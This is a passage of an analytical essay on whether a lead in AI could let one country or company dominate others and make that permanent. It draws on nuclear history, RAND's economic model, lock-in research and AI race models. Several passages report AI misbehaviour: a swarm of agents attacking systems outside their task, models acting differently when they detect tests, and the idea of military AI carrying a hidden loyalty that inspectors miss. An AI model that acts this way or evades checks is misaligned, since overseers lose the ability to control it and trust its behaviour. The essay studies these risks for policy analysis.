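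AI might shorten that time considerably. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s, while countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. The leader could then get ten times as much equipment for the same money, but its advantage would be tenfold only if its rival's costs did not fall. If the rival's costs fell to a fifth, the leader would get twice as much as the rival for the same money.

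As with the two developers on the same accelerating path, the size of a lead in production depends on how fast production grows. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every year on average. If two countries double their stocks of weapons every year and one is six months ahead, it has 1.4 times as many as the other. If both double their stocks every month, it has 64 times as many. For a six-month lead to give a 100-fold advantage, stocks would have to double in under four weeks, and no factories have come close to that pace.

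Software attacks avoid much of the delay because the target has already installed the hardware. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a military that had no superintelligence. However, Chinese models trail by only about four to seven months on measures of cybersecurity ability, and a follower can use its own model to find and repair flaws before an attack. Disabling an army's computers for a week also wouldn't let the attacker rule the country afterwards unless it had forces ready to act during that week.

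### Coalitions of weaker powers

Premise 4 requires the leader to be able to overrule everyone else combined. Pimpale observes that alliances make the nuclear problem harder, because an attack on one NATO member could force the attacker to disarm several nuclear powers at once. The difficulty depends on who leads. China would face the arsenals of the United States, Britain and France, which are allies. The United States would face Russia and China, which have no mutual defence treaty, though either might retaliate for an attack on the other if it expected to be attacked next.

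In conventional war, quality has to be very high to make up for numbers. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916 that when every unit can fire on every enemy unit,

fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

A coalition with three times the leader's forces is then nine times as strong if their units are of equal quality, so the leader's units have to be more than nine times as effective to win. Real battles rarely fit the formula exactly, and AI might change the number of units as well as their quality. If robots do the fighting and the manufacturing, a coalition's larger population is much less of an advantage.

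A coalition also has to form and hold together. Its members would need to share their best AI, which they may be reluctant to do, and the leader could offer some of them protection or access to its models in return for staying out. Readers commenting on Katja Grace's post about Bostrom's chapter disagreed about what the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru prove. One took them as proof that a few hundred men with better technology can defeat millions. Others replied that epidemics killed many of the defenders and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could recruit allies in the same way. If so, a leader needs only enough strength to ensure that the side it joins wins, which is a smaller gap than it would need to defeat everyone else. It then has to keep its allies from turning on it once they see how the war is likely to end.

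### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, 49 months later. For most of its monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg gave the stockpile figures up to 1948 in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), and the American government later released the figure for 1949.

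| Date | American bombs |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 |
| Mid-1946 | 9 |
| Mid-1947 | 13 |
| Mid-1948 | 50 |
| Mid-1949 | 170 |

The United States could not have used even this many bombs at short notice. According to Rosenberg, the military kept the bombs of 1945 to 1948 unassembled, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The country had also shrunk its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947.

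In May 1949 a committee of officers under Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. A commenter under Grace's post similarly noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. So American planners did not think the United States had enough atomic bombs to win a war with them alone, despite the weapon's reputation as decisive.

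Some people still wanted to exploit the American nuclear monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear war, or waging one, before it had its own bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann also advocated a preventive attack. Several senior officers agreed, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, according to Pimpale. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, rejected it because of how many people it would kill, even though American nuclear forces were still far superior. The restraints Bostrom describes therefore applied in practice, especially moral objections and expected losses.

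The American government first tried a peaceful alternative, the Baruch Plan of June 1946. An international agency under the United Nations would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. Permanent members of the Security Council could not have vetoed punishment for violations. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted. He had also already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the plan would have ended it while the Americans kept their knowledge of how to build one. The American nuclear monopoly neither frightened him into accepting nor stopped him from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

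Soviet spies helped end the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design. But David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Stealing the design saved two or three years at most, because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors and plants.

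The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. On 20 September 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union had already tested one three weeks earlier. Because the American government expected its lead to last about four more years, it had little reason to act on it sooner.

The lead in invention lasted four years, but the United States had a large stockpile for only about the last year, and the Harmon committee estimated that even that was too small. The case shows that a country can use up much of its lead before it has the weapons, the plans and the will to exploit it. It doesn't prove that domination was impossible, because the United States might have done more if it had put its whole economy into making bombs from 1945.

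### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike a nuclear bomb, advanced AI could help design its own successor and build the equipment needed to use it. It could also help with intelligence, logistics and industry. The delay between inventing the technology and gaining power from it could therefore be much shorter than it was in the 1940s. The leader might also find ways to disarm rivals without killing many people, which would remove much of Eisenhower's objection.

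Other differences make domination harder for an AI leader. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during the American monopoly, but an AI leader today would face rivals that already have them. Its lead over the nearest follower would probably last months, compared with four years for the American lead. A rival that steals a model's parameters can run the system as soon as it has enough chips, whereas the Soviet Union still needed years of construction after receiving Fuchs's information.

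A lead in AI is also harder to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that different governments are likely to reach different conclusions about how it changes the balance of power. In 1949, one Soviet test showed the world that the American nuclear monopoly was over. A leader in AI may never be sure that its advantage is decisive, and a rival may not believe it is even if it is. Threats then work badly, because a rival will give in without a fight only if it accepts that it would lose.

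### RAND's model of the economic route

A leader might not need a weapon to overrule everyone else if its economy outgrew theirs. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. If one country grew at 30% a year and another at 3%, the ratio between their economies would increase about tenfold in a decade. The gap would widen this much only if the slower country couldn't adopt the same technology.

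Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, modelled when such a lead would last. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an economic lead that feeds on itself, where the follower can no longer restore the balance in time without a large outside shock. The model tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc: the quality of their AI, how widely each economy uses it, and the hardware available to run it. All three are on a logarithmic scale.

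Each gap affects the others. Better AI is worth using more widely, and wider use provides experience that improves the AI. Both raise the leader's income, part of which it can spend on more hardware. A hardware shortage limits how widely the AI can be used. Knowledge also spreads to the follower, the leader's market fills up, and rivals build their own data centres, all of which work against the leader's advantage.

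When hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, the model reduces to two equations. With T for the technology gap and U for the gap in use,

yearly change in T = aT + bU

yearly change in U = cT + dU

The numbers a and d measure how each gap would change by itself, and each is negative if its gap tends to close. The number b measures how strongly use improves technology, and c measures how strongly technology increases use. The lead compounds if a + d is above zero or if b × c is larger than a × d.

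Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would close by itself at about 20% a year, and a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the lead fades. If b and c are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the technology leaks to the follower at the same rate. If T and U both start at 0.1, the leader is about 22% richer at first. After 20 years, it is only 3% richer in the first case but more than four times as rich in the second.

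A hardware shortage slows the leader's expansion but can also protect its lead. If the leader puts enough of its extra income into chips and data centres, it can expand faster than the follower, even while the follower is learning the leader's methods. In Sytsma's most extreme case, this investment reaches about 10% of national income a year.

Sytsma ran the model about 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, because nobody knows the real ones. He varied the length of the leader's head start and whether investment responds quickly or slowly. The table shows the results after 20 years when investment responds quickly.

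| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays under 100-fold | Leader at least 100 times richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

With slow investment, the last column ranges from 39% to 58%. A longer head start barely affects whether a lead fades, but it makes an extreme lead more likely. The outcome in the middle column is milder than it sounds, because the leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

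These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of what will happen. He drew *a*, the tendency of the technology gap to close or grow by itself, from between −0.3 and 0.5. About five eighths of the runs therefore assumed that better AI widens its own lead, as in an intelligence explosion. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases in which the leader became 100 times richer. The leader got that far ahead in roughly 78% of them, compared with about 5% of the other runs. Nearly all of the remaining 82 cases came from reinvestment in hardware.

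The upper end of the range also depends on only the leader automating its AI research. Sytsma supposed that automation makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress becomes a lasting gap. That share would be smaller if a follower automated its own research a few months later. The model therefore shows what follows if premises 2 and 3 are true but adds little evidence that they are.

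A lead usually takes years to become extreme. In Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years in runs with a self-widening technology gap and about 14.5 years in the others. Some of the runs with a self-widening gap took only three years. The follower therefore usually has time to respond, but a late response works much less often when the technology gap widens itself. When the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, strong measures against the leader's research and hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of runs without a self-widening gap, but in only 12% of runs with one.

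Sytsma doesn't claim that a much richer bloc could give orders to a poorer one. His model leaves out armies and alliances, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners keep control of it. The American economy is roughly a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. This is partly because North Korea can threaten South Korea and because China has an interest in its neighbour, but a 100-fold gap in income is not enough by itself. It could become enough if the leader used the money to build defences that stopped every missile, in which case the economic lead would work through a military one.

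### A company compared with a state

A company that builds the best AI lacks the army, nuclear weapons, police and authority to tax that a major power already has, and it operates under a government that has them. Commenting on Grace's post in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. He wrote that even if it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest share of world output. A larger company would need a smaller gap. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2024, so a company spending $100 billion a year would need to become about 27 times as productive to match them.

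A company could match a government's budget without having an army. Christiano thought a government was much more likely to seize an economically dominant company's assets than the company was to take other people's. Governments can do this with the forces they already have, by arresting executives or occupying data centres. He allowed for an exception if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, because a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90% of them before anyone reacted.

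Pimpale's distinction between public and covert capabilities explains much of the difference between states and companies. A state can announce a weapon and benefit from others' fear of it. If a company announced that it had a drone army, its government would confiscate the drones, so the company would have to build them in secret and strike without warning. The need for secrecy rules out most routes that require large factories or years of growth.

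A company would therefore need to control or capture a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes one method, in which the developer of military AI secretly makes the systems loyal to itself. The company then needs only enough of a lead to make the army depend on its systems and to keep inspectors from finding the hidden loyalty. That gap is much smaller than the one it would need to defeat the army, but it would give the company power over only one country. To overrule the rest of the world, the company would still need everything the state would have needed.

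More likely, a government would take control of the company or direct how it uses its best models. The lead that matters for premise 4 would then be the country's lead over other countries, not the company's lead over a domestic competitor.

### The gap and the time to use it

Premise 4 depends on how large the gap is and whether it lasts long enough for the leader to turn capability into power. In the earlier example of runaway growth, a leader six months ahead was at least twice as capable as the follower for ten months, but at least five times as capable for only two and a half. The economic route took about three years even in Sytsma's fastest runs, so it requires a lead that keeps growing for years. An attack through software might be possible within two and a half months. A plan that requires large numbers of new sensors, interceptors and drones would be fast enough only if AI had already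 transformed manufacturing.

A leader with a bigger gap would need less time to prepare a disarming attack, because a more capable system can design weapons faster and find attacks that need less equipment. But waiting for the gap to grow gives the follower time to catch up, and gives rivals time to attack the leader's data centres to stop it. Pimpale therefore expects a leader that is willing to act to take the first opportunity that seems almost certain to work. Nobody knows how large a gap on a capability index would make a disarming attack almost certain to work, and the leader couldn't work it out from its test scores.

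The time to act also includes steps that better AI may not speed up much. Someone has to believe that the advantage is real, persuade a government to use it, and accept the risk that a single missed submarine could retaliate. The United States had four years after 1945 to make such decisions before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A leader with a few months would have to make them before it knew how well its own system worked. How long it could keep control if it succeeded is a separate question.

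## Whether the leader's advantage could be made permanent

According to premise 5, a leader able to overrule everyone else can make the result last. Writers often confuse such a permanent advantage with being ahead, partly because they use "lock in" for both. When Anthropic proposed in a paper to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, it meant staying ahead for a while. The same paper warns that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good.

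### Leading, dominating and fixing an outcome

A country can lead without dominating. American AI companies are several months ahead of Chinese ones, but neither they nor their government can give China orders. A power can also dominate without making its rule last. Nazi Germany, which Hitler intended to last a thousand years, controlled most of continental Europe in 1941 but fell in 1945, after 12 years. An outcome can also become permanent without anyone dominating. Human extinction is the clearest case. Another would be independent groups settling distant parts of space, if no authority could ever coordinate them again.

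Lock-in, in the strict sense, is a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time once established and that nobody can undo. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), written in 2022 by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a wider definition. Under it, a feature of the world is locked in once its long-run form is no longer notably uncertain, because far fewer outcomes remain realistically possible. This includes a dictator who could call an election at any time but never will. The philosopher William MacAskill treats such cases as central in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

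### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, called his own account of societies lasting billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021). Finnveden and colleagues argue in detail that lock-in is feasible, but they don't argue that it is likely. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

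Their argument begins with how an institution could store its goals. A written constitution preserves only words, and nobody can ask the people who wrote it about a dilemma they never considered. A stored AI mind that had learned in detail what a goal means could answer such questions. The institution could also keep several copies of the AI's data and correct each symbol by majority vote. If each copy of a symbol has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong for about one symbol in 3,400 with three copies and one in two billion with 11. The copies would have to be far apart, so that no single accident could damage most of them.

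The institution then needs AI systems that carry out the goal. Soldiers, police officers and officials have their own interests, and an institution that replaced them with AI would no longer depend on their loyalty. The AI systems would only need to be about as capable as people, so they would be easier to control than superintelligence. To stop the systems' values from drifting as they learn, the institution could often reset them to a tested state, give several of them the same task and follow the majority, and have less experienced copies check the more experienced ones. In hard cases, it could ask an unaltered copy of the original system for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

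Finally, Finnveden and colleagues suppose that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or escaping into space. The most extreme method would be to have an AI watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, around six times what the world produces. But computing prices have fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between 2% and 100% of today's world output. The researchers think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

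Natural disasters would be a small threat. Toby Ord estimates that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing an unrecoverable collapse. At that rate, a civilisation has a 37% chance of lasting a million years, and one run by AI should have a better chance because it needs neither harvests nor sunlight.

### What ended earlier regimes

If the argument is right, AI could remove the main causes that have ended regimes in the past.

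| Cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the ruler | Stalin died in 1953, and his successor denounced him three years later | A ruler could train an AI to imitate him, or live much longer through better medicine |
| Succession | Mao's successors opened China's economy to private business | The institution could copy its AI officials instead of replacing them |
| Revolt | Soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds in 1917 | AI soldiers would have no other loyalty |
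| Defeat | The Allies defeated Germany in 1945 | A world power would have no foreign enemies |
| Drift of values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Designers could choose the values of new AI systems |

The evidence is mixed on how much the first two causes matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A longer life would therefore add little to most dictators' time in power unless AI also protected them from revolt and defeat.

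The effect on revolt could be larger. Rulers have always needed other people to fight and work for them, which gives soldiers the power to mutiny and workers the power to strike. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar said that laws, elections and strikes could formally remain but no longer restrain an elite with vast AI workforces, so that elite would not need a coup.

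### How a temporary advantage might become permanent

A new regime would not need all of this technology on its first day. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It can make the government permanent only if the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk is 10% in the first stage and halves each time, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the government will eventually fall, but it still has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or more than 10,000 years.

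A leader might also turn a short lead into a lasting one without fighting anybody. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a country or company that seizes unclaimed resources in the solar system, gains perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, and outgrows everyone else. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether the United States could use its lead in rockets to shut rivals out of space, and how rivals might fight back. SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. Building an industry in space would probably take years, so the leader would have to stay ahead that long.

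### Whether the leader controls its own system

The argument about enforcement works only if someone knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues think people could solve this problem with enough time and effort, partly because a dominant institution could ban competing AI and work slowly. A leader still in a race doesn't have that time, because it has to control its system well enough to win before it can ban competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that developers who ignore safety may be the first to reach superintelligence.

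The same paper notes that frontier models can often tell when they are in a test and sometimes behave differently. This is a problem for any plan that relies on testing AI systems for loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the system would notice any clue that gave the test away. That doesn't help a leader whose human staff have to test a system more capable than they are.

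If the leader loses control of its AI, the outcome could still be permanent, but the AI's goals would last rather than the leader's. An AI with unintended goals could store and copy them by the same methods.

Some researchers doubt that an intelligent system's goals would stay fixed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that living things don't keep their values in a separate module, and argues that truly intelligent AI would have to be flexible too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how an AI could come to want for its own sake something it first sought only as a means. Finnveden and colleagues accept that individual systems might drift, which is why they propose resets and supervision.

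Those safeguards have to work every time the institution replaces its AI with a better one. If each replacement has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that it survives 69 replacements is about half. The institution could avoid this risk by never upgrading. Finnveden and colleagues think that a civilisation willing to give up growth and new technology could quite easily keep its values stable for millions of years. But the institution could safely stop upgrading only if no rival was still improving its own AI.

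### Disagreement among the winners, and surprises

The winners would also have to agree on what to preserve. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would never use a decisive AI advantage to destroy them. This would be difficult partly because a government's intentions can change greatly as officials come and go. A government that wants to make an outcome permanent faces the same difficulty, because the people in office would have to bind their successors. Those in office might also turn the technology on their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

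Finnveden and colleagues consider reaching agreement a larger obstacle than cost. They suggest that a group could first make society stable in other ways and decide on its values later. It could also protect a procedure, such as democratic voting, and leave everything else open to change. The leader's institutions would then last even if its policies changed.

Unforeseen events are the hardest to plan for. If the stored judges couldn't agree on a new situation, the institution could choose a safe option that wasn't the best, and keep its systems away from the question in future. This would work better for a philosophical puzzle than for an emergency that requires the right answer. Keeping many copies protects against separate accidents, but a single flaw could disable them all if they run the same software. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure whether a cyberattack could cause worldwide damage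 in such a centralised system, and concede they can't rule out every source of drift.

### Advantages that last without domination

A leader that never dominates anyone could still have a lasting influence, for example through technical standards. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that technologies often become entrenched more because of sunk costs, established routines and the need to coordinate than because they are better. A business that builds its software and procedures around one company's models has all three reasons to stay. According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), replacing a model is often harder and more expensive than moving to another cloud provider. Still, customers can switch if a rival offers enough, and AI that writes software should make switching cheaper. *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that market dominance has rarely been permanent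 and that AI both strengthens established firms and creates openings for new ones.

Control of the chip supply takes longer to undo. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each part of the AI supply chain is using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, as if nearly nine equal firms shared the market. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000.

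Rivals of the United States control some of these inputs. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu finds that such control depends mostly on industrial capacity, not geology. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves, for example, but does 93% of the processing. Other countries could build their own supply, but a new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first production, and replacing refineries takes even longer.

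The first country to lead can also write rules that outlast its lead. In 1945 the main victors of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council. Britain and France still have theirs, long after losing their empires, because any amendment needs the consent of all five permanent members. Such a rule is almost impossible to reverse formally, but countries can ignore the council or act outside it, so its rules matter only while enough countries comply.

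Early choices about what AI systems value are currently easy to reverse. Developers describe the behaviour they want in a document called a model specification, train the model to follow it, and can change the document for the next model. Anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. Patell and Guest consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into these specifications. To make that commitment last, each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. Nobody can yet train a system to do this reliably. The method could also preserve bad principles and would make a faulty system harder to correct.

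### What a slightly weaker rival changes

A leader with a close follower doesn't have the uncontested dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. The follower could shelter the leader's opponents, build weapons and keep improving its AI. The leader would have to keep improving its own AI too, so it couldn't freeze it to prevent drift. Even a peaceful rival could weaken the leader's regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

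Present leads are also much shorter than the time lock-in might take. The first stage in MacAskill's example lasts ten years, while Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Unless the leader disabled its rival or stopped it from catching up, the rival would be equally strong long before that stage ended.

Lock-in would still be possible inside a single country that could hold off every attack. MacAskill considers a future in which defence is always much easier than conquest, so each power keeps whatever it held at the start. The leader might then keep a larger share permanently, but the follower's share would be just as secure.

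The leader and the follower could also agree to make an outcome permanent. MacAskill describes a treaty under which both countries make all their military and police AI loyal to the treaty. Each would need proof that the other had done so. Patell and Guest explain that this requires checking the goals of every known system and confirming that no secret ones exist, which might require inspectors to track large amounts of computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that such an agreement could last even if both sides came to regret it, though it would preserve terms that the follower had accepted.

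## How a close rival changes the choices of the leader and of others

A close follower affects how the leader behaves long before anyone can dominate. A developer five years ahead could stop for a year to test its newest system and still be in front. A developer six months ahead might fall to second place if it did the same, so it has a reason to skip the tests. The leader's rivals can hurry, agree to a joint pause, sabotage the leader's work, or wait and bargain.

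### Why close competitors cut safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which safety precautions slow teams down. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

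Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which gives it a chance of almost s − Δ of succeeding. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. The follower prefers to lose when

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without losing. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a follower that chose just under 0.4, because the follower prefers a 40% chance of success to none. If the leader cut its safety level to 0.3, the follower would cut its own to just below 0.2. The cutting stops when the leader reaches 0.1 and the follower has no precautions left to drop, at which point the leader wins with a 90% chance of disaster.

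| Lead | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The lead is measured in the same units as safety, so a follower can offset a lead of 0.5 by dropping half of all possible precautions.

Teams are less careful when they know more about one another. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and 67% when every team knows them all. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Public rankings of AI models could therefore make a race more dangerous, although governments would need similar information to check whether a rival was keeping an agreement.

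In the model, the race happens once, the winner takes everything and every precaution slows a team down. Real developers also lose customers and face regulators if their products do harm. The model predicts that two companies as close as Anthropic and OpenAI would take almost no precautions unless there was very little enmity between them. Yet Anthropic delayed the main training of its next AI system from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post. This six-week delay doesn't refute the model, but it is longer than the model predicts for a company with no lead over its main competitor, so the model is a better guide to whether a close rival discourages precautions than to how much.

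### A lead as time to spend

A leader can also use its lead to slow down, as Amodei (2026) proposed that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI had started to advance much faster by helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment.

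His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would coordinate their safety standards and their pace, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He limits any slowdown in the second step to the size of the American lead over China. If democracies slowed down more, he wrote, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead".

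The plan needs more time than this limit allows. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Using up the whole lead would therefore give at most one year, the low end of the one to two years he wants. He also proposes lengthening the lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his methods, including tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation.

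*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called in November for a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. If all research stopped during each wait, two 90-day waits or thirteen 14-day waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working.

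According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the September essay. The US and Chinese governments did not support it. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

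Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, argued that people never consider the lead large enough to allow slowing down. People in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead first and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models had trailed American ones in repeated evaluations, yet people kept describing China as catching up.

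Qian attributes this to arguments about other Chinese strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. She concludes that the obstacle is mainly psychological, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

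Part of the reluctance is more justified than she allows. A leader that uses up its whole lead ends up level with its rival, so a cautious government would keep some of it in reserve. It would also plan around a low estimate of the lag, and the published estimates for Chinese models range from about 4 to 14 months. But neither point explains why nobody has named a figure. Racing faster to gain time for later caution also brings on sooner the dangers that the caution is meant to address.

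Slowing down may shrink the lead less than Amodei's limit implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They distill American models, buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy efficiency gains that American companies have already tested. If American companies held each model back for another six months, the gap might hardly change.

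Gan's model, in which the follower gets most of its progress from the leader, gives an extreme version of this result. The follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. The leader normally puts half its computing power into making its AI more capable. It could cut that share to under 1% and the follower would still not overtake it, because a follower that catches up has nothing left to copy. If Chinese companies can do more on their own than Gan assumes, the leader could cut its share much less before being overtaken.

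But keeping the lead doesn't make a slowdown safe. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. One rule he tests, which resembles Amodei's waiting period, makes researchers use models from some months earlier. If only the leader follows this rule, the risk from its own programme falls from 75% to 68%, but the combined risk from both countries rises to 87%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when its AI is most capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous stage. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period, with 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, cuts the combined risk to 41%. These percentages come from a scenario, but they suggest that the timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length.

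### Whether both sides would prefer to pause

If both countries slowed down together, neither would lose ground to the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual objection, that each would do better by cheating, misdescribes the choice. It assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could take over their own country.

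They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives these values to a single state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If the state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11%. Even inspections that are far from perfect could give a state that much confidence.

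The result depends on setting the value of winning the race alone at 2. If it were 12, each state would race whatever the other did, and the choice would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to win evidently think that victory is worth much more than a joint pause. Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who accept that the winner would face a serious risk of war, loss of control or a coup.

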